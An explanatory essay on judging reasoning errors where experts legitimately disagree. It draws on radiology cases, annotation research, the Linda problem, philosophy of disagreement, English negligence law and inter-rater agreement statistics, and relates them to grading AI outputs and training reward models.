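# What counts as a reasoning error where experts legitimately disagree

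## Why do experts disagree about whether reasoning is wrong?

AI developers rely on people to judge what their systems write. Some judgements are about facts, such as whether a date is right. Others are about reasoning, such as whether a conclusion follows from the evidence, whether the writer left something out, or which step in a long chain went wrong. A person who gives these verdicts is a *grader* (papers also say annotator or rater). Each verdict is about an *item*, which may be a single step, a whole argument or a pair of answers. Developers use the verdicts to train new systems and to check finished ones, and for both purposes they would like each item to have one correct verdict.

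Competent doctors, lawyers, philosophers, forecasters and AI safety researchers can read the same argument and disagree about whether it contains a mistake. A spreadsheet of their grades doesn't show why they disagree. One of them may have misread the argument, but sometimes each has a good reason for their grade, and rereading more carefully would change nothing.

### Wrong conclusions and faulty reasoning

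Sound reasoning can lead to a false conclusion. A forecaster who rightly puts the chance of rain at 90% will still see a dry day one time in ten. Bad reasoning can also end well. *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* (Onder, Yarasir and colleagues, 2021) describes a 67-year-old woman who kept coughing up blood while repeated scans showed no cause. A radiologist then mistook a calcified nodule in her lung for an aneurysm, and the hospital sent her urgently to specialists, who found no aneurysm. Because she was already in the operating room, they also examined the arteries that supply the airways, found abnormal vessels there and blocked them. The bleeding did not return during a year of follow-up. A grader who went by the outcome would have marked the radiologist's mistake as a success.

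So the grader has to look at the argument itself, which can go wrong in several ways. It may contain an invalid step, where the conclusion would not follow even if everything before it were true. An example is "strokes cause weakness on one side, this man is weak on one side, so he has had a stroke." The argument may also start from a false premise. One radiologist in the same collection attributed changes in a woman's lungs to radiotherapy, although she had never had cancer. Or it may leave out evidence. Another radiologist, who knew that a patient had stomach cancer, concluded that the cancer had spread and overlooked a displaced feeding tube on the same scan.

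An expert may also weigh the evidence badly. Another radiologist concluded that a torn airway had caused a girl's lung to collapse. He dismissed a colleague's suggestion that a difficult intubation had blocked the airway instead. When he read that such tears usually come with severe chest injuries, which she did not have, he looked for exceptional cases that would support him. Her lung was working almost normally by the second day. Weighing evidence badly is probably the hardest of these faults to prove, since there is seldom a written rule for how much each fact should count.

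Onder and colleagues report that radiologists distinguish an "error", which leaves no room for dispute, from a "discrepancy", which is a justifiable difference of opinion. Their example of a discrepancy is a 13-year-old boy who fed pigeons and arrived short of breath, with small hazy spots on his lung scan. One radiologist diagnosed an allergic reaction to the birds, citing the boy's history and antibodies. Another thought a rare disease of the lung's veins was more likely, citing an enlarged artery and a dilated heart chamber. They discussed the case and put both diagnoses in the report, but each still believed his own.

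### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Some kinds of work leave much more room for reasonable disagreement than others. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A *crisp task* has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Proving a theorem is crisp because a mathematician can write the proof in a formal language and a program can check every line against fixed rules. If any line breaks a rule, the proof fails, whoever wrote it. A *fuzzy task* lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Judging what a study implies is fuzzy, and no program can check that judgment line by line.

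People who write tests for AI systems tend to choose tasks with clear right answers. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing these tests, advises rejecting tasks with subjective grading, such as a request to make a game more fun. Its rough criterion is that if two experts each wrote a checking program from the task description alone, any answer that passed one program should pass the other. The LessWrong post *benchmarking real work* argues that this preference for easily scored tasks makes models look more capable than they are, because tests rarely include the fuzzy work that needs human grading.

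Some fuzzy tasks are easy to grade. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could state exact criteria. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task "hard to supervise" only when human judgement on it is systematically flawed, and they argue that AI safety research is full of such tasks. People can also disagree on tasks that look simple. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, mention image labellers who disagreed about whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird".

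*Conceptual questions* are at the far end of the spectrum. They have no accessible true answer and no accepted method for settling them, although arguments about them can still make progress. An example is whether a perfect copy of a person would be the same person. A trial could test whether a drug works in 78-year-olds, so that question isn't conceptual.

### Five doctors and a stroke drug

In an invented example, an AI system writes, "The drug cut strokes in patients under 70. This patient is 78 but otherwise similar, so the drug should help." Five doctors grade the step; three accept it and two call it an error.

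Real doctors often reason this way, partly because they have little choice. According to *Comparison of Treatment Effect Estimates for Pharmacological Randomized Controlled Trials*, nearly three-quarters of trials in major journals excluded older patients, and doctors commonly assume that a drug works as well in the old as in the young. Strictly speaking, the step is invalid, since both premises could be true and the drug could still fail. It also requires the unstated premise that age does not change what the drug does. Even the two doctors who object may therefore do so for different reasons. One may think the unstated premise is false, while the other thinks it is possible but poorly supported.

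At least five things could produce the three-to-two split.

| Source of disagreement | How it could divide the doctors | What might end it |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | One reads "under 70" as "under 80" | A second look |
| An ambiguous text | "Should help" means "will probably help" to some and "we ought to prescribe it" to others | Clearer wording |
| Unequal knowledge | Two have read a trial in older patients that the other three have not | Sharing the trial |
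| Different standards of evidence | Three carry a result over unless they see a reason not to; two want data from patients this old | A new trial, perhaps |
| Different values | Some count only the strokes prevented; others care as much about side effects | Possibly nothing |

Slips are the simplest case. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects and who mostly attributed slips to fatigue or to shortcuts such as scanning for keywords. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) distinguish *annotation errors*, which are labels given for invalid reasons such as a slip or a misread instruction, from *human label variation*, which is when the same item gets different labels, each for a valid reason. Disagreement due to unequal knowledge is hard to classify this way. A doctor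 who has not read last month's trial has a good reason for his label, but would still change it after reading the trial.

The instructions can be ambiguous as well as the item. If nobody told the five doctors whether "error" means "does not follow" or "unsafe to act on", they may be answering different questions. Harvey and colleagues distinguish this from what they call impossibility, where the item itself contains too little information. The invented item has that problem too, because it never names the drug. Some graders may also be reluctant to call something an "error". Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were less willing to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited.

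Experts can disagree because some know more than others. Suppose the drug is aspirin. *Low-Dose Aspirin and the Risk of Stroke and Intracerebral Bleeding* (Cloud, Williamson and colleagues, 2023) analysed a trial of 19,114 older people, nearly all aged 70 or over, with no previous stroke. Aspirin did not significantly reduce strokes caused by clots, and bleeding inside the skull rose by 38%. A doctor who knows this has a concrete reason to reject the AI's conclusion, but it is less clear that the jump in age was the mistake. Earlier trials, mostly in younger people, had already suggested that aspirin did little to reduce the total number of strokes, so the weak point may be the AI's first premise.

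Doctors can also know the same facts but ask for different amounts of evidence. For *Physician Perspectives on Reducing Curative Cancer Treatment Intensity*, Rocque, Andrews and colleagues (2022) interviewed 39 American oncologists about applying trial results to kinds of patients the trials had barely included. Twenty-four (61.5%) were comfortable doing so, twelve (30.8%) only in some cases, and three (7.7%) not at all. Those in favour said the tumour's biology mattered more than the patient's age or race, and that they had always had to work from incomplete data. Those who hesitated worried about groups with very few participants and about harm over a young patient's remaining decades. The split is close to the invented three-to-two one, but the comparison is loose because the trials tested giving less treatment and the oncologists were describing their own practice, not judging someone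 else's argument.

Neither camp is unreasonable. *Exclusion rates in randomized controlled trials of treatments for physical conditions* says it is often reasonable to assume that benefits and harms found in trials carry over to ordinary patients, but gives a case where this assumption misleads. In trials of ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drugs, doctors had to treat between 9 and 25 people with kidney disease for about three years to prevent one case of kidney failure. The estimate is more than 100 for patients in ordinary practice, who were less likely to develop kidney failure and more likely to die of something else first.

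Doctors with different values can disagree about a drug even after a trial has tested it in the relevant patients. A trial reported in 2026 tested a statin, which lowers cholesterol, in 9,971 healthy people aged 70 or over. The Medical Letter's *Statins for Primary Prevention in Older Adults* (2026) reports that the drug cut heart attacks, strokes and related events by 30%, from 15.5 to 10.9 per 1,000 patient-years. It did not reduce deaths from cardiovascular causes or lengthen life free of dementia and disability. A doctor who wants to spare patients a non-fatal heart attack will say the drug helps. One who cares mainly about years of independent life could say, from the same figures, that it doesn't. The Medical Letter suggests that doctor and patient decide together. The trial also doesn't settle whether a doctor reasoned well if she concluded ten years earlier, from results in younger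 patients, that statins would help older ones. She would have been right about the events, but her evidence might still have been too thin.

Real disagreements mix these sources. For *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, panels of three radiologists looked for six kinds of finding on 1,100 chest X-rays. They disagreed about fractures mostly because someone had missed one. They also differed over how large a heart must be to count as enlarged, and over how to classify cloudy patches in the lung that they all saw. Disagreements about nodules had all three causes.

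Other researchers sort the sources of disagreement differently. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) uses an older three-way scheme of ambiguous content, unclear guidelines and differences between graders, and *Beyond Consensus* (2026) uses the similar categories of data, task and annotator. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), which applies such schemes to legal cases, notes that their broad categories overlap and that they differ mostly in details suited to each task. *Beyond Consensus* also separates random variation from systematic variation. In the stroke example, misreading a number is random, since the doctor will probably read the next item correctly, but wanting data from older patients is systematic, since that doctor will object to the next item of the same kind too.

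### From five verdicts to one label

Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed 132 publications, divide labelling projects into four stages. A team designs the task, recruits graders and collects their labels, assesses the quality of those labels, and then either improves them or settles on final ones. At the third stage, most teams assess *reliability*, which is how consistently repeated or independent gradings of the same items give the same result. They usually measure it as agreement between graders. High agreement does not show that the labels are right, because graders can share the same misunderstanding.

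The next step is *aggregation*, which is any rule that turns several labels into one, such as a majority vote, an average or a senior expert's decision. With a majority vote, the stroke item's label is "no error". That becomes its *gold label*, the single label that everyone who uses the item later treats as correct. (Harvey and colleagues keep "gold" mostly for expert labels and call a majority label "silver", but many papers use "gold" for both.) The team could instead store a *soft label*, a distribution over the options, which here would be 60% "no error" and 40% "error". Several of the researchers in the interviews believed their items were genuinely ambiguous but had to choose one label because the next stage of the work required it.

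Developers may next train a *reward model* on human judgements to score outputs, then use its scores to train another model. If the reward model receives only the gold label, it learns the same thing from a three-to-two split as from a unanimous vote. Xu and colleagues point out that the major public preference datasets, which record which of two answers people prefer, contain either one grader's label or a single consensus label. Developers may also use an *automated judge*, a language model that scores outputs in place of human graders. These judges often have to pick one winner even when people's preferences differ.

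The last stage is the audit, in which someone checks the system's reasoning or the judge's verdicts. If the automated judge calls the stroke step an error, an auditor who has only the gold label will record this as the judge's mistake, even though two of the five doctors also called the step an error.

### Why neither blanket rule works

Treating every disagreement as an error would spare a team this sorting, but it can blame graders for problems with the task. Harvey and colleagues cite research on project managers who did roughly this. When agreement was low, the managers rejected the work of large numbers of graders and refused to pay them, although low agreement on that scale more likely pointed to unclear instructions or unanswerable items, which new graders would have faced too. The rule is also wrong about most disagreements in at least some data. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis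 of two preference datasets in which graders disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and pure annotation error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. The dissenters may even be better informed. In the aspirin version of the example, the two doctors who object could be the only ones who have read the trial, and removing them as unreliable would leave three who had not.

Disagreement can also come from error, because some graders rush, guess or click at random. Without a check on quality, one careless click can make any faulty step look defensible. Teams began collecting several labels per item partly to catch such graders. Fleisig and colleagues want to preserve disagreement, but they accept that their approach will see little use unless teams have other ways to maintain quality. One option they mention is mixing in control items so clear that no honest, attentive grader could get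 them wrong.

Experts also make mistakes. In another of the radiology cases, a man had fallen two metres, and the on-call radiologist reported one fracture in a neck vertebra but missed a second in the same bone. A second review found it, and the doctors ordered a further scan to check for a damaged artery. The artery was undamaged, but if the hospital had treated the two readings as a difference of opinion, nobody would have had a clear reason to order the scan.

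## Can a view held by competent experts still be an error?

The radiologist who missed the second neck fracture would presumably have accepted the correction once a colleague pointed out the fracture. An expert who looks again, understands the objection and keeps the same opinion is harder to judge, especially if other competent people agree with him. Psychologists faced this problem when they found that most people, including doctors, break a simple rule of probability. Philosophers have argued about whether the same evidence can support two opinions, and courts have to decide whether a doctor was negligent when respected doctors testify on both sides.

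### The Linda problem

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described an invented woman called Linda to 142 undergraduates. Linda was a clever, outspoken philosophy graduate of 31 who had cared about social justice and joined anti-nuclear protests. They asked the students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second option.

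That answer can't be right, because it breaks the *conjunction rule* of probability. For any A and B, P(A and B) ≤ P(B), since every case in which both are true is also a case in which B is true. If 10 of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, at most 10 are feminist bank tellers. The rule doesn't determine how likely Linda is to be a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman accept that people with different knowledge or beliefs may give the same event different probabilities. They object when one person ranks a narrower possibility as more likely than the wider one that contains it. They think people do this because they judge by resemblance, and Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller.

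They also checked for innocent explanations, such as students taking "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist". When the wider option read "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still rated the narrower one as more likely. When asked which statement they would bet $10 on, 56% chose the narrower one. Training helped when the two statements were easy to compare. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake, compared with 82% of untrained students using a similar rating scale. But when the same two statements appeared in a list of eight, 85% of doctoral students in decision science ranked the narrower one as more likely, about the same share as among beginners.

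Doctors did no better with medical questions. In one problem, a woman had a blood clot in her lungs after a gallbladder operation. Shortness of breath is a typical symptom, and partial paralysis is a very unusual one. Across five problems of this type, in an average of 91% of rankings, doctors judged the unusual symptom plus a typical one more likely than the unusual symptom alone. They don't seem to have misread the problems, since 60 of the 62 doctors who answered a follow-up question had understood that the patient might have other symptoms too. The researchers confronted another 24 doctors with their own answers. A few mentioned the nature of clinical experience, but none defended their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed.

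### Where do the rules come from?

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen had argued two years earlier, in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), that experiments of this kind could not show people to be irrational. As Stein summarises the argument in *Rationality and Reflective Equilibrium*, the rules of good reasoning and people's actual ability to reason both come from our intuitions about what good reasoning is, so the two cannot diverge. The most sophisticated version relies on *reflective equilibrium*, the process of adjusting general rules and judgements about particular cases until they fit each other. Cohen allowed that people make mistakes when they are tired or distracted. But if nearly everyone gives an answer and sticks to it, he would suspect that the experimenter had applied the wrong rule.

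This defence gives little support to the doctors, who gave up their answers after a moment's reflection. Tversky and Kahneman also point out that the conjunction rule holds in "Baconian" probability, an alternative system that Cohen himself had developed. The defence gives somewhat more support to the untrained students. In another test, 58 of them read an argument for each answer, and 65% found the argument from resemblance more convincing than the valid one. If ordinary people's intuitions decide what counts as good reasoning, it isn't obvious why those students should be counted as wrong.

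Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, made a different objection, that some statisticians apply probability only to repeated events and would not use its rules to judge whether one particular woman is a bank teller. He also complained that the researchers chose a rule first and ignored what the question would mean to a reader. In ordinary English "probable" can mean "plausible", and "and" doesn't always mean what it means in logic. In his example, a sensible person might say that a patient on the verge of death is more likely to die within a week than within a year. That person has taken "within a year" to mean the rest of the year, after the first week, and so has correctly answered a different question.

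According to *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, Gigerenzer objected that researchers had assumed which norms apply to single cases, but he did not deny that such norms exist.

### What the experiments settled

Some of this disagreement can be tested. People are much less likely to rate a combination as more likely than one of its parts when they are asked about numbers of people instead of percentages. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. Only 25% did so when asked how many of 100 men fit each description. Gigerenzer reports that similar wording cuts the error in the Linda problem from about 85% to 20% or less. In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), Kahneman and Tversky replied that judgements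 of frequency also have large biases.

The two sides then ran experiments together. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) call this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree on a test in advance and an arbiter, here Mellers, collects the data. Hertwig suspected that people read "bank tellers and feminists" as the two groups added together, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". In one of his earlier experiments, 30% of the participants who saw that phrase asked which reading he meant. He predicted that "bank tellers and are feminists" would remove the conjunction effect, and Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't. Each student saw one of the three descriptions in the table and estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted it.

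| What else the students had to judge | "Bank tellers" | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One other occupation | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Nothing | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Five other categories, ranked first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

Kahneman was right in the first and third experiments and Hertwig in the second, a split neither had expected. Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman conceded that the experiments had found conditions in which people stop judging by resemblance. They still disagreed about why the extra items mattered. *Frequency Estimation and Semantic Ambiguity Do Not Eliminate Conjunction Bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), a larger replication with 1,032 participants, found the effect for Linda again but no support for Hertwig's explanation. It found no effect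 for James, a second invented person.

So the effect is real, though it depends on the wording and on the person described, and misreading "and" is probably not the main cause. But no experiment of this design could settle whether any of the students made a mistake, because each saw only one of the descriptions and so none gave two estimates that contradicted each other. Gigerenzer had made this point about earlier experiments. Tversky and Kahneman answered that people seldom see the two options side by side in everyday life, so separate groups give a more realistic picture of how people reason.

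The same difficulty affects anyone who grades forecasts. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% to a complete break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations the next year. Another group gave an average of 0.47% to a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a break. The two events together can't be more likely than the break alone, but the averages don't show which forecasters erred. A grader needs both estimates from the same person to call that person's forecasts incoherent.

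Psychologists have also looked at who follows a rule, reasoning that it is probably a good one if people who understand the problem better are more likely to accept it. Of 150 students who took the Linda problem, the 121 who broke the conjunction rule had scored on average 82 points lower on the SAT, the American college entrance test, than the 29 who kept it. That result favours Tversky and Kahneman, but the same approach gives an odd result on another problem. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test always detects it but also wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, one sick person and about 50 healthy ones will test positive, so a randomly chosen person who tests positive has about a 2% chance of being ill. Students who answered "over 90%" scored higher on ability tests than those who answered close to 2%. Few people would conclude that 2% is wrong, so test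 scores seem to be weak evidence of which rule is right.

### Can the same evidence support two opinions?

The Linda problem concerns a rule that nearly every theory of probability includes. In most expert disputes, nobody has broken a rule like that, and the two sides draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether both sides can be rational in such cases.

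*Uniqueness* is the view that a body of evidence supports exactly one attitude towards any claim (belief, disbelief, suspended judgement or a particular degree of confidence). *Permissivism* is the view that the same evidence sometimes supports more than one. If uniqueness is true, whenever two experts with the same evidence reach different conclusions, at least one of them has misjudged the evidence, even if nobody can tell which.

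Roger White defended uniqueness in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005), using the example of a juror. Suppose the evidence permits her to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. Instead of weighing it, she could take a pill that gives her one of the two beliefs at random. Either belief would be rational, so it is hard to explain what she would gain by weighing the evidence. White takes this to show that the evidence never permitted both beliefs.

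Permissivists reply that people have different standards for getting from evidence to belief. Miriam Schoenfield argued in *Permission to Believe* (2014) that a juror who trusts her own standards has a reason to follow them, because she expects them to lead her to the truth more often than a pill that gave her a belief at random. She can still admit that another juror's standards are reasonable. Thomas Kelly, in *Evidence Can Be Permissive* (2014), drew on William James's point that we want both to believe truths and to avoid believing falsehoods. These aims conflict, because the surest way to avoid false beliefs is to believe very little. If no single balance between them is correct, a cautious person may suspend judgement where a bolder one believes.

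This looks a lot like the split among the oncologists, and among the five doctors, over how far to extrapolate from a trial result. Permissivism gives a reason to call both sides rational, but it doesn't make everything they might say rational. A juror can have a bad standard, such as that tattoos prove guilt, or apply a good one carelessly.

### The restaurant bill

Suppose two equally able and equally well-informed experts learn that they disagree. David Christensen's example in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) is a restaurant bill. Five friends agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. Two of them, equally good at mental arithmetic, work out the shares. One is confident that each person owes $43, and the other is just as confident that it is $45.

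On Christensen's *conciliatory* view, each friend should become much less sure of their own answer and take the other's about as seriously. Adam Elga gives a more exact version in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Before doing the sum, a person should ask how likely she is to be right if the two of them disagree. If the answer is 50%, she should be 50% confident that she is right once they do disagree. Otherwise, Elga argues, she could side with herself in every dispute, count each one as her friend's mistake, and conclude that she was the better calculator without checking any of the bills.

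On a *steadfast* view, a person may sometimes keep her opinion despite disagreement. Kelly argued in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) that the friend who did the sum correctly has better support for her answer than the friend who slipped, even after they learn that they disagree. He later moved to a middle position, in which both the original evidence and the disagreement count.

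Suppose the bill was $180. With a 20% tip it comes to $216, and a fifth of that is $43.20. The friend who said $45 may have added 25% by accident. Philosophers on both sides agree that he made a mistake, but they disagree about how confident his friend should have been in her own answer after hearing his. The correctness of an answer and the confidence placed in it should therefore be judged separately. If she stayed 99% confident, a conciliationist would say that she reasoned badly even though her arithmetic was right.

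Christensen adds a case in which the other friend announces that each share is $450, more than the whole bill. That answer is absurd on its face, so nobody has to give it equal weight, however good the friend usually is at arithmetic. Elga points out that people who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many related moral questions. They may have no reason independent of those questions to regard each other as equally reliable, so the advice to meet halfway doesn't apply in the same way. Many disputes between schools of thought are probably more like the disagreement about abortion than the one about the bill.

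### Newcomb's problem

The friends could settle their argument by checking the bill on a calculator, but nothing comparable has settled the argument over Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. In the problem, a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. Before the player chooses, a very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both.

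If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box win $990,000 on average. People who take both win $11,000 on average, from the certain $1,000 plus a 1% chance of the million. That is the case for taking one box. The case for taking both is that the million is already in the closed box or it isn't, and the choice can't change that. Either way, taking both boxes gets a player $1,000 more than taking one.

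David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers about Newcomb's problem in their PhilPapers surveys. In 2009, 31% accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes and 21% towards taking one. The rest gave other answers, such as that they were undecided or didn't know the problem well enough. In 2020, with a larger and broader group, the figures were 39% and 31%. Decision theorists favour two boxes more strongly than other philosophers do, but some of them would take one.

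One-boxers and two-boxers agree about the payoffs in Newcomb's problem but disagree about whether a good decision is one that is correlated with good outcomes or one that causes them. A grader can still find plenty of errors in essays on the problem and in the answers of language models, which researchers now test on similar questions. For example, "taking one box makes the million appear" and "two-boxers will win more on average" are both wrong, and philosophers in both camps would reject them.

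### How courts treat expert disagreement

Judges have to decide cases even when experts disagree, and they usually know less medicine than the witnesses. English law uses a test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam broke bones in his pelvis during electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors pass a current through the brain to cause a seizure. His doctors had not given him a muscle relaxant. Some doctors routinely used relaxants to prevent fractures, while others avoided them because they carried a small risk of death. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

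A practice can pass the *Bolam* test without the support of most experts. In *De Freitas v O'Brien* (1995), the Court of Appeal accepted that about 11 specialist spinal surgeons, out of more than 1,000 surgeons, could be a responsible body. This protects minority views, but it could also protect a small group's bad idea.

The House of Lords dealt with that risk in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy with breathing problems suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to come when nurses called her. She said she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, so the court had to decide whether that would have been defensible. Five experts testified that any competent doctor would have inserted the tube. Three disagreed, noting that the boy had seemed well between attacks and that the procedure has its own risks. Lord Browne-Wilkinson said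 that for an expert opinion to be accepted, the experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. In rare cases, he said, a judge may reject an opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis. He did not think this was one, and the family lost.

Solicitors in Hong Kong routinely handed over a buyer's money in return for a promise that the seller's solicitor would send the documents later. One seller's solicitor ran off with the money. In *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984), the judges found the solicitors who had handed it over negligent, even though nearly the whole profession did the same, because the risk was obvious and easy to avoid.

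*Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) made an exception for advice. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9 to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this, because she thought the danger to the baby was small and that women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and the boy was born with severe disabilities. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant, or that the doctor should realise this patient would. How much risk to accept is largely a question of values, so agreement among doctors doesn't settle it. The exception is fairly narrow, because the same court held in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) that the *Bolam* test still determines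 which treatments count as reasonable options.

American appeal courts face a similar question when they review a trial judge's findings of fact, which they may overturn only if they are "clearly erroneous". The Supreme Court explained in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1948) that a finding is clearly erroneous when the whole record leaves the reviewing judges firmly convinced that it is a mistake, even if some evidence supports it. In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), it added that if the evidence allows two views, a trial judge who picks either one has not clearly erred, even if the appeal judges would have chosen the other. Appeal judges decide points of law afresh, however. Applied to grading, this approach would mean being strict about whether a step follows and more lenient about how someone has weighed the evidence.

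### The stroke drug in court

Three of the five doctors accepted the AI's inference from patients under 70 to a patient of 78, and two did not. The comparison with courts is loose, because courts judge what doctors do rather than single sentences, but still useful.

Under *Bolam*, a doctor who prescribed the drug on this reasoning could defend herself if the three doctors represent a responsible body of opinion, and she could do so even if only two of the five had supported prescribing it. A doctor who refused to prescribe it could likewise rely on the other two. Neither decision is negligent merely because other doctors would have made the opposite one.

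*Bolitho* would require a closer look at the three doctors' reasons. Suppose they explain that trials seldom include people of 78, that age is not known to change how the drug works, and that they have considered the risk of bleeding. A judge would probably accept that, although the step is still deductively invalid. If they say only that 78 is not much more than 70 and have never thought about bleeding, their agreement shouldn't be enough to justify their view. Under *Montgomery*, the patient may also need to know that the evidence comes from younger people, even if all five doctors think it is not worth mentioning.

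### Errors by whose standard?

Some reasoning fails by every standard that a competent person in the dispute would defend. Examples are the $450 share and the claim that taking one box makes the million appear. Many experts may still accept such reasoning. Nearly all the Hong Kong solicitors followed a practice that none of them could justify once someone had described the risk. An argument also doesn't become sound or unsound when its supporters die out, which is roughly Kelly's point about Newcomb's problem. A grader therefore has to consider the reasons people can give as well as how many people hold the view.

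Other reasoning fails by the reasoner's own standard. The doctors who misjudged the blood clot already accepted the rule they had broken. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) describes an experiment in which people had to say which half-hidden cards they needed to see to test a rule. Many asked for only one. When the experimenters uncovered a second card, these people agreed that it proved the rule false but insisted that they had never needed to see it. To establish this kind of error, a grader needs to know what the reasoner accepts, which usually means asking a second question.

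In the remaining cases, people differ only in the standard they have chosen, as the two camps do over Newcomb's problem. The stroke-drug argument could belong in any of these groups, depending on details missing from the AI's sentence. If the drug is aspirin and the patient has never had a stroke, the large trial in older people counts against the conclusion, whether or not a doctor is normally willing to extrapolate. A doctor who requires data from older patients for every other drug, but not for this one, and has no reason for the exception, fails her own standard. If no such trial exists and each doctor is consistent, the doctors differ only over how much evidence to require. In that case, a reader learns very little from the word "error" unless the grader also records which standard the step failed.

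## How is agreement between graders measured, and what do the numbers hide?

A team with several verdicts on each item usually wants one figure for how well its graders agree. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) compares more than a dozen formulas for calculating it, and two of them can lead to opposite conclusions when applied to the same grades.

### Agreement beyond chance

*Percent agreement* is the share of items that two graders label the same way. Suppose two graders check 100 steps of reasoning and agree on 90. If nearly every step is sound, two people who accept almost everything without reading it will agree about as often.

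*Cohen's kappa*, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for such coincidences. It suits two graders who each choose one label per item from an unordered list:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would match if each flagged their usual share of steps, such as one in ten, but picked the steps at random. Kappa is 1 if the graders always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

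| | Errors rare | Errors common |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag the step | 5 | 45 |
| Both accept it | 85 | 45 |
| Only the first grader flags it | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second grader flags it | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

If errors are rare and each grader flags 10 steps in 100, they would by chance both flag a given step 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both accept it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and if the graders actually agree on 90% of steps, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If errors are common and each grader flags half the steps, chance agreement is 50%, and the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.80.

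*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to three or more graders, provided every item has the same number of grades. Observed agreement on an item is the share of pairs of graders who agree. If n graders label the item and nⱼ of them choose option j, that share is the sum of nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) over all the options, divided by n(n − 1). For the five doctors who split three to two over the stroke drug, it is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (5 × 4) = 0.4, or four agreeing pairs out of ten. The team averages this share over all items. To get chance agreement, it squares the fraction of all labels that went to each option and adds up the squares.

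### When most labels are the same

The drop from 0.80 to 0.44 illustrates the *prevalence problem*: when one label dominates, kappa can be low even though the graders nearly always agree. The low figure is informative here, although some statisticians call the effect a paradox. Where errors were rare, the graders flagged 15 steps between them and agreed on only five. Where errors were common, they flagged 55 and agreed on 45. The poor agreement on rare errors should worry a team that wants to find faulty steps.

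The effect can also produce meaningless kappa values. For *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters scored 14 AI models that analyse data about the Earth. They agreed on 13 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, but the reported kappa was 0.00 both times. If one rater gives every item the same score and the other differs even once, kappa is always zero. If all the scores are identical, the formula divides zero by zero, so kappa is undefined.

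It can be hard to tell whether a low kappa reflects real disagreement or just the prevalence of one label. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026), four language models judged 1,139 AI-written answers to questions about criminal law. They labelled each answer as fully supported, partly supported, unsupported or contradicted by the legal passages supplied with the question. Pairs of judges agreed 84.3% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.379. The researchers point out that 86% of the labels were "fully supported", which raised chance agreement to 74.7%.

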